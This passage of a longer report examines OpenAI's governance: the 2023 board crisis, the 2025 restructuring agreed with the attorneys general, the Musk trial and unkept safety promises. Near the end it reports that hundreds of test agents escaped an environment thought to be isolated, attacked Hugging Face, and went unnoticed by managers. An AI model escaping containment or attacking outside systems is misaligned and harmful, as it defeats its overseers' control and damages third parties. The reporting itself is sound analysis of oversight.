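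The sworn evidence and the law firm's summary are mostly about honesty and oversight, although press accounts at the time often described a fight between people who wanted to slow down and people who wanted to sell products. Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper she published in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever also thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Honesty and safety overlap because a board learns about safety largely from the chief executive. If directors cannot rely on what he tells them, they cannot judge whether a release is safe, even if every release so far has been harmless.

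### How people without a vote won

Nobody outside the board had a legal right to reverse its decision. The investors, Microsoft and the employees each had some informal leverage, but needed one another to make it effective.

The investors' leverage came mainly through a planned sale in which employees would sell some of their shares to outsiders. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. A stake worth $1 million at the company's previous valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the price employees got in February 2024, but for a few days after the dismissal its owner had reason to fear that it was worth nothing. The money in such a sale goes to the employees, so its collapse would not have reduced OpenAI's cash. The threat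 of collapse gave the staff a reason to press the board but put little direct pressure on the directors.

No public record shows that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and it hardly needed to, since the directors already knew how much OpenAI depended on it. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole team had more effect. An employee who resigns alone loses a salary and a team and may achieve nothing, but the offer let employees threaten to leave together without working out where they would all go. Microsoft also wanted a quick settlement because its share price had fallen on the news. One assessment in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* calls its chief executive, Satya Nadella, "instrumental" in Altman's return and in the choice of the new board.

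The employees had the most leverage. If everyone who threatened to resign had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's models and name, but with only about 70 people to run the company. Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk in 2017 that the threat of a resignation would not restrain the head of a company close to AGI. They were probably right about individual resignations, but in 2023 nine-tenths of the staff threatened to leave together, to restrain the board and bring back the chief executive.

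The threat was never tested, because the board gave in before anyone had to act on it. Signing a letter carries little risk once most colleagues have signed, and some of the 700 who signed might have stayed. The directors could not easily find out how many would have without risking the company.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission. That argument makes most sense if closing the company would stop dangerous work, but the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled. The board had not publicly identified any dangerous work it wanted to stop.

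Altman himself has called the outcome a failure of governance. On a podcast that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work" (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, he added that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct, because every formal decision that week was the directors' to make.

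### Superstakeholders and amoral drift

The Harvard chapter treats the episode as a case of amoral drift towards profit, driven by OpenAI's employees and Microsoft as superstakeholders. Ordinary shareholders can only vote or sell, but skilled staff and a cloud provider can also withhold the labour and computing power the company needs to run. OpenAI had given both its employees and Microsoft a financial reason to want fast growth.

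OpenAI had little choice but to pay employees with shares. A young company cannot match the salaries of its richest competitors, and banks seldom lend to a business that may fail. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer, because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. A large shareholding may lead them to accept that risk for the chance of a fortune, especially if other AI companies would hire them the next day.

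The chapter also suggests that the directors' misjudgment of how the staff and Microsoft would react may have come from having no shareholders to answer to and being far from the daily work. Sutskever's testimony fits this. He worked among the employees and had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

The chapter calls its account of OpenAI speculation, and the letter neither confirms nor refutes it. People who admired Altman would have signed, as would those who had heard no good reason for the dismissal or feared the company was about to collapse. Since 91% signed, employees with small stakes must have signed nearly as readily as those with large ones. Sutskever said he was not concerned that weekend about losing his own shares, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. Nobody asked the staff to choose between profit and safety, because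 the board had not told them that safety was at stake.

The pressure from investors is better evidence for the theory because their financial motive is plain. But "drift" implies gradual change, and these events took five days in November. For the theory to hold, the company must have moved towards profit beforehand, so that the directors discovered on Friday how little control they had left. McCauley's doubts about the nonprofit's oversight and Toner's account of the ChatGPT release both support this.

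If superstakeholders are the problem, changing how companies pay them should help. The chapter considers paying them in shares, with the number depending on whether the company meets safety goals over about three years. A board that had itself drifted could not measure safety fairly, so the chapter prefers an outside body similar to Anthropic's Trust. Some dangers would also appear only after the three years.

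Another proposal is to sell unusual kinds of debt and pay staff and suppliers with the cash instead of shares. The company might not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Few investors want to buy such debt, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars.

Safety-linked shares probably would not have changed the result in 2023. The shares would still have become worthless if OpenAI collapsed, so their owners would have had the same reason to sign. Such pay might influence hundreds of smaller decisions in ordinary times, but it does little to help a board that the staff believe is about to destroy the company.

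### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that mission guardians, such as OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees, can be too weak, but they also worry that guardians may do too much. Outsiders can't replace the guardians, and nobody can tie their pay to results because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. The guardians may therefore take drastic steps that cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and also setting back the mission as the guardians understand it.

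They think it happened first at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company whose founders had combined business with progressive causes since 1978. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company and agreed to an independent board with 11 seats, two of which Unilever filled. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent board was responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity.

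For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont, where job losses would have devastated the local economy.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. It did so because he also sold the ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and Israeli law did not let him serve one area and refuse the other. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors publicly objected that they had not approved that sentence.

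At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the shares. Customers, politicians and an activist investor also put pressure on Unilever, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by handing over the local business and the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic names. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, without needing a licence that the directors might refuse to renew.

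The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter's evidence is stronger on the mission than on the financial effects. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very soon after the announcement, and that its chief executive later left. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same period, and the news stories they cite link the fall in the shares to rising commodity prices and the chief executive's departure partly to a failed takeover. The directors' defeat was also only partial. The licensee never received the English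 trademarks, and in the settlement Unilever promised to buy Palestinian almonds and give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

Mission guardians do not always come into conflict with investors. The drug company Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey both have outside investors and a controlling foundation or trust. Fried and Reiter argue that the missions of these controlling bodies match investors' interests so closely that a severe conflict cannot arise. For example, Hershey's trust supports a school, and higher profits give it more to spend. A nonprofit's mission is less aligned with investors' interests when it may require holding back the company's best product. This difference limits how much AI companies can learn from the good record of Denmark's foundation-owned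 businesses, of which Novo Nordisk is the best known.

| Company | Has outside investors | Mission may conflict sharply with profit | What Fried and Reiter conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Yes, through its parent company | Yes | Guardians harmed investors and their own mission |
| OpenAI in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Guardians endangered investors and set back their own mission |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Lower risk, because a very large majority of stockholder votes can end the Trust |
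| Novo Nordisk, Hershey | Yes | No | No severe conflict |
| Bosch, Mozilla, Patagonia | No | Does not matter here | No investors to harm |

OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided harm. Their holdings might have become worthless in November, but by February outsiders were buying shares at a valuation of $80 billion. The claim about the mission is based on what happened afterwards. Altman stayed, and the directors who had most wanted to restrain him left. Researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left too. Fried and Reiter conclude only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

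Some of those departures might have happened anyway. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety before the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he resigned in 2024 because he had a big new vision that better suited a new company. He still owned shares in OpenAI and may have been tactful, but his testimony does not support the claim that he left because of the dismissal.

Fried and Reiter doubt that investor-appointed directors would have caused either crisis. Such directors would probably have called Microsoft before acting. But ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives who mislead them, and the directors' main complaint was that theirs had misled them. Their willingness to risk the whole company afterwards was more unusual, but it lasted only until Wednesday. The theory of guardians who do too much describes the dismissal and the board's refusals that weekend fairly well, while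 amoral drift better describes its surrender.

### Structure, preparation or choice of leader

Sutskever called the process rushed and thought this was because the directors had little experience of board matters. The record supports him. The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but he knew of no attempt to question the witnesses he had named. They chose an interim chief executive who within three days wanted Altman back. They gave their most important partner a few minutes' notice, too little to win its support. Their public statement made a serious charge without supporting it, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them had probably never met.

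The directors had a reason to act quickly, because if they had interviewed executives for a month, Altman would probably have heard of it and could have rallied his supporters first. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". But the directors could have hired lawyers to check the documents, made sure that Murati would stand by the decision, and written a fuller explanation for the staff to read on Friday afternoon, all without losing the advantage of surprise. A fuller explanation might have identified Murati as the source of the evidence, which may be one reason the directors never gave one.

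Better preparation might have split the staff, and Microsoft's offer would have been worth much less if half of them had wanted to stay. But it would not have given the board its own computers or ended the employees' interest in the share sale. The structure made the directors vulnerable and their conduct left them with almost no allies, but how much each contributed is hard to judge because nobody has seen the same structure with a well-prepared board.

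OpenAI chose its leader long before either problem arose. Sutskever and Brockman had doubted Altman's motives in 2017 but went on working with him, and by 2023 the investors, the main partner and the staff were all attached to him personally. The longer a board waits to act on its doubts about a successful leader, the harder it is to remove him. Altman's supporters would reply that there was no mistake to correct. Nine-tenths of his employees wanted him back, which is real evidence about his leadership, even if we can learn little from it about what he told the directors.

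Sutskever has since become pessimistic about finding a better kind of leader. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, probably be skilled in the use of power. He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for someone others would call a saint to reach that position, and he compared choosing such a leader to choosing between politicians. If he is right, the leaders a board most needs to be able to remove will often be the best at preventing their own removal.

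### What two cases can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission conflicts sharply with profit. In two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not dismiss the guardians, and both arrangements broke down in public. Two breakdowns in two cases are compatible with a fairly low risk. If each arrangement independently had a 30% chance of breaking down, both would do so 9% of the time.

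Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 20 years before it failed, and OpenAI's lasted less than five. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's business and could undo what the independent board had done. OpenAI's board had formal control of the whole company, and it took the company's own staff to stop it. A rule general enough to cover both cases offers little guidance on how to design a similar arrangement at another company.

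The superstakeholder theory has even less evidence behind it. It rests on one crisis, and mainly on a letter that people could have signed for several reasons. A second case would help most if it made those reasons easier to tell apart. For example, a board might dismiss a chief executive and publish its reasons when no share sale was pending, or employees might threaten to leave over a safety decision that would make them richer.

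OpenAI's case shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail within a week, even when no investor has a vote. A single case does not show that such a power must fail, or that directors should never use it.

Fried and Reiter predict that any company that installs guardians in future will copy Anthropic and let a very large majority of investors remove them. Such a rule would have given OpenAI's investors a lawful way to remove the directors, whom the staff and Microsoft forced out by threatening a mass departure. It would not have helped the directors find out whether Altman was telling them the truth.

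## 2024–2026: OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general and the Musk trial

Sam Altman's return in November 2023 changed OpenAI's board members but not the board's powers. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and investors still had no vote in choosing its directors. In 2024 OpenAI set out to end that arrangement, and its newest investors made some of their funding conditional on a change. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop them from misusing their assets.

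### Money with a deadline

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back, or turn it into debt, if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. The investors also wanted OpenAI to remove the caps on their returns.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a shorter deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI would receive $10 billion first and the rest around the end of the year, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by 31 December 2025. Missing that date could cost OpenAI about three times what it had raised in the 2024 round.

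None of these investors could vote on OpenAI's legal form. They influenced it as Weiss describes, by controlling the next instalment of money, except that they had already written the threat to withhold it into a contract.

In December 2024, OpenAI said it wanted to restructure because it expected to need far more capital than its founders had imagined, and investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who financed the mission. That was true, but OpenAI had designed the structure that way in 2019, when it told investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

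### The first plan and its reversal

Under the plan OpenAI published that month, the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, at a price set with independent advisers, and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Former employees and civil society groups objected for two different reasons. A coalition of California nonprofits worried mainly that assets built up under a charity's protection would pass too cheaply into private hands, a concern that a higher price would have resolved. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025 whose signatories included former OpenAI staff and the economist Oliver Hart, argued that the nonprofit needed control so that someone could put the public ahead of profit if AGI came close. The letter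 held that no sum of money could replace that control, because OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI safe and beneficial, and a rich grant-maker without control could not do that.

The two attorneys general had the legal standing that these critics lacked. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A state official can therefore sue OpenAI on humanity's behalf, but nobody can do this with Anthropic, even though its certificate also names humanity.

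Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, carried out his own. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, and OpenAI also credited conversations with civic leaders.

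The critics supplied arguments and publicity, but only the attorneys general could credibly threaten a lawsuit. The investors had set their conditions to speed up the restructuring, but those conditions also gave the attorneys general more leverage over it. Because of SoftBank's deadline, a suit that lasted past December could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if the company won.

### The settlement of October 2025

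On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general announced that they would not object to a revised plan. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that the Foundation controls. OpenAI said the Foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%.

Microsoft had to agree to new terms as well. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI can now look for other suppliers, but a commitment of that size preserves much of the dependence on Microsoft that weakened the board in 2023.

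The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract between Bonta and OpenAI, gives the fullest public account of who controls what. The table compares the nonprofit's main powers before and after the restructuring.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board governed it directly | The Foundation appoints a separate board and can remove its members |
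| Mission against profit | The mission came first under the partnership agreement | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance it with other interests elsewhere |
| Stopping a release | A committee of the nonprofit could do so | The same committee can, with a contract to back it |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The nonprofit decided | The Foundation must consent, and must first tell California |
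| Profit | The nonprofit received everything above investors' caps | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares |

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, but its control comes from special shares called Class N, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore gain no right to choose the board, however many shares OpenAI sells. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those normally carry no vote. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval for a sale, for a change to the stated mission, and for most new shares that could vote on directors.

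This control may not be fully secure. Both attorneys general describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other stockholders may also be able to remove directors. The Foundation also keeps its rights only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule than the open-ended balancing the law requires of other public benefit corporations. The company's certificate forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests at all when deciding such issues, so they could not lawfully justify a dangerous launch on the ground that it would please investors.

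But most decisions affect safety indirectly, if at all. A plan to double the sales team, or to move chips from research to a popular product, may look like ordinary business even if it leaves less time for testing. Directors may weigh profit against the mission when an issue doesn't concern safety, and they have to decide for themselves whether it does. The 2019 partnership agreement put the mission ahead of investors' profit on all issues. The new arrangement does so on fewer issues, but it is easier to enforce because a state official holds a signed contract.

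### What the nonprofit gained and gave up in money

The restructuring replaced the caps on investors' returns with ordinary shares. Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

OpenAI never published most of the caps, so their total is unknown. Suppose that they added up to $1 trillion, that the nonprofit would have received everything the company paid out beyond that, and that later share sales do not reduce the Foundation's 26% stake.

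| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With shares, the nonprofit gets a portion of OpenAI's value from the first dollar. It does better than it would have under the profit caps if OpenAI becomes only one of the world's most valuable companies, but far worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. The founders had designed the caps for an OpenAI that dominant.

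OpenAI partly replaced the lost money with a warrant, a right to more shares that takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the lost money it would replace.

The exchange also gives the nonprofit shares it can sell or borrow against now, when it might otherwise have waited decades for the company to reach the caps. California made its agreement depend on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but neither state published a calculation that would let others check this.

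### Two boards with mostly the same members

Before the restructuring, one board governed both the nonprofit and the company. Now the Foundation's board supervises the company's board, and most of the Foundation's directors sit on both.

The attorneys general required only a little separation between the boards. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to serve on its board alone. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's first trustees, whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

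*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review on an advocacy website, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, so nine of them also sit on the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to dismiss the company's directors, they would need four of those nine to vote with them for a majority.

Directors who sit on both boards have a duty to the mission when acting for the nonprofit, but when acting for the company they must also weigh investors' interests on matters other than safety. The agreement addresses this by requiring annual training on the difference, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge who qualifies.

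*OpenAI Report Card* also objects to the directors' outside interests. It cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. It says Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs one of its commercial partners. The website calls this a pattern of self-dealing. Such holdings create a conflict of interest, but they don't show whether OpenAI overpaid. A supervisory board made up of other people would be better placed to examine that.

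Completely separate boards would also have had drawbacks. In 2023 the outside directors knew too little about the company and badly misjudged how its staff would react to Sam Altman's firing. Directors who attend both boards' meetings hear what managers are planning, may find it easier to persuade them, and are less likely to start a public fight between the two boards. OpenAI's supporters can reasonably see that last point as a strength, but critics who want the Foundation to be willing to fight will see it as the main defect.

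### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's strongest safety power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees can only replace directors.

The nonprofit's board, not the attorneys general, set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the agreement with California records that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The attorneys general kept the committee in the nonprofit, when it could have moved into the company, and barred its chair from the company's board. The chair may still attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly see, plus anything further they are told about safety.

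The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its membership, and the Foundation's board could replace a strict chair with a lenient one who met the same formal conditions.

A committee of part-time directors also needs staff who can tell it what is wrong. The *Not For Private Gain* coalition doubted in November 2025 that a few part-time directors could do the committee's work. The agreement partly addresses this by letting the Foundation use the company's employees, models and research without charge. If the two sides disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. But those employees still work for the company whose models they would be examining.

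Critics say OpenAI has weakened the internal teams on which such a committee relies. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that it says OpenAI dissolved over about two years, most recently the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

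That same month, OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment it believed was isolated. Hundreds of the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The power to stop a release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees development, so it could perhaps have demanded a safer testing environment. But it would have had to know that the existing one was weak, and the managers who report to it apparently did not know that agents had escaped.

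Two months later OpenAI did hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after deciding that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither article mentions the committee.

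No public account shows the committee stopping a release or ordering a change against the wishes of OpenAI's managers. It may have done so in private, or managers may have held the Astra model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. Outsiders cannot tell whether either of these happened or whether the committee does very little. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing how often the committee has asked for changes, without revealing what they were.

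### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk asked a federal court to go much further than the attorneys general had. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning it had taken money given for a public purpose and used it for something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, saying that Altman and Brockman had used his early donations to build a business that could make them rich.

Musk wanted the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion. He also sought more than $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, or more than $180 billion, according to Capital Brief. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to Musk.

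The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and the jury took less than two hours to reach a verdict on 18 May. All nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue once he knew of the conduct he complained about, and they concluded that he knew of it by 2021 but waited until 2024. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims.

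This ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its mission or whether its leaders had stolen a charity, as Musk claimed. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors' verdict form covered only the time limit.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". No decision on an appeal has been publicly reported. He faces a difficult appeal because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as the jury's finding on when he knew enough to sue. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported that finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

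The lawsuit also shows why a rival is an awkward guardian of a charity. Musk had founded a competing company, xAI, by the time he sued. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* recounts that OpenAI's lawyers argued he wanted to slow OpenAI down. Musk denied it. His claims could have been right whatever his motive, but if he had won everything he asked for, a competitor would have removed the leaders of one of the few companies at the frontier, much as a hostile rival would want.

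The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the dismissal of Musk's claims does not stop them from enforcing the nonprofit's duties. They and OpenAI's critics can also use the trial's public record, which includes sworn testimony about Altman's candour and documents about his investments.

### Whether the attorneys general succeeded where others failed

OpenAI's leaders and investors wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but the two attorneys general resisted, and more than a year later the nonprofit still has control. The attorneys general thus placed a lasting limit on the company's leaders, which directors and investors had not done. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 gave way within a week.

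The attorneys general were less exposed to the pressure that defeated the board, because their offices did not depend on the OpenAI staff who had threatened to resign or on Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Fried and Reiter point out that when OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025, it found this difficult because it had begun as a nonprofit supervised by two states. Anthropic began as a company with stockholders, so no attorney general could have stopped it from changing its Trust on the same grounds.

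But a state also has economic interests, and an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta's office had won. The agreement itself mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits.

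The case for the settlement is that it kept a public-minded body in charge without cutting OpenAI off from the money it needed. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, made this argument in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praising the "flexibility it needs to compete". If OpenAI had lost half of SoftBank's money, less constrained rivals might have overtaken it, and a nonprofit controlling a company far behind the frontier can do little about how AGI turns out. The Foundation also gained assets that could make it one of the largest charities in the world.

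Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its principles. This is a slight overstatement, since the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023. But they had to reverse the decision, and the restructuring did not make a second attempt easier. It did not reduce the staff's power to leave, and it gave employees and investors shares with uncapped returns, so they would have more to lose if a dismissal threatened the company's value.

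Fried and Reiter worry instead that guardians will do too much. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of Anthropic's supermajority override, so the attorneys general also preserved that danger when they preserved the Foundation's control. Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians as well protected as OpenAI's.

The attorneys general kept some oversight of OpenAI. The company must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. Delaware also receives notice of significant governance changes.

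None of this lets an attorney general veto a decision. Bonta would have to persuade OpenAI to change its mind or go to court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case against a company of its size. The agreement also gives him no say over which models OpenAI builds or how it tests them.

After the Hugging Face attack, Delaware and California both began new investigations. Delaware subpoenaed OpenAI about a year after approving the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Bonta had issued his own subpoena in October, and on 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company.

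The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the Hugging Face hack. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

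Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for a company that investors valued at $852 billion. The court may count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost the company far more.

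The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (activities that endanger a community), not on charity law. California could have brought the same claims against a company not controlled by a nonprofit.

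## 2023–2026: leaders' promises under competition, money and government pressure

The leaders of OpenAI and every other frontier AI company decide how to train and test their models unless a court intervenes, and the public mostly has to rely on their promises. Between 2023 and 2026, these leaders withdrew or broke some promises that were hard to keep and accepted real losses to keep others. Their choices test the premise that a leader's character changes what a company does.

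### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips and machine time that AI research uses. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and hoped to solve the central technical problems within those four years.

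Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's managers set computing budgets every quarter and could grant extra chips in between, but they routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions.

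Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said the company would concentrate more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Their response explains a change of research strategy but not the missing chips, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about them.

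The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the machines every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised share would have been 2% of the new total. Even so, the percentage let outsiders see that OpenAI had fallen short, which a general promise to take safety seriously would not have done.

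Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company. They thought he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about chips. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier. If the five are right, the company's public commitment depended in practice on one executive's influence over his colleagues.

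### Anthropic seeks money from the Gulf

Anthropic never formally promised to refuse money from Gulf governments. But when the managers of FTX's bankruptcy were selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported at the time. Anthropic did not rule out Abu Dhabi, whose fund Mubadala became the largest buyer.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a memo, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Anthropic was still losing money, even though its sales had risen from a rate of $1.4 billion a year in March to nearly $4.5 billion.

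Amodei conceded in the memo that the deal would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted purely financial investments and still objected to building the largest AI data centres in the region. He also saw that the hope of further money could give such investors soft power over the company, much as Weiss describes in venture funding. His answer was to take what money he could get without conditions and hold firm if the investors asked for more.

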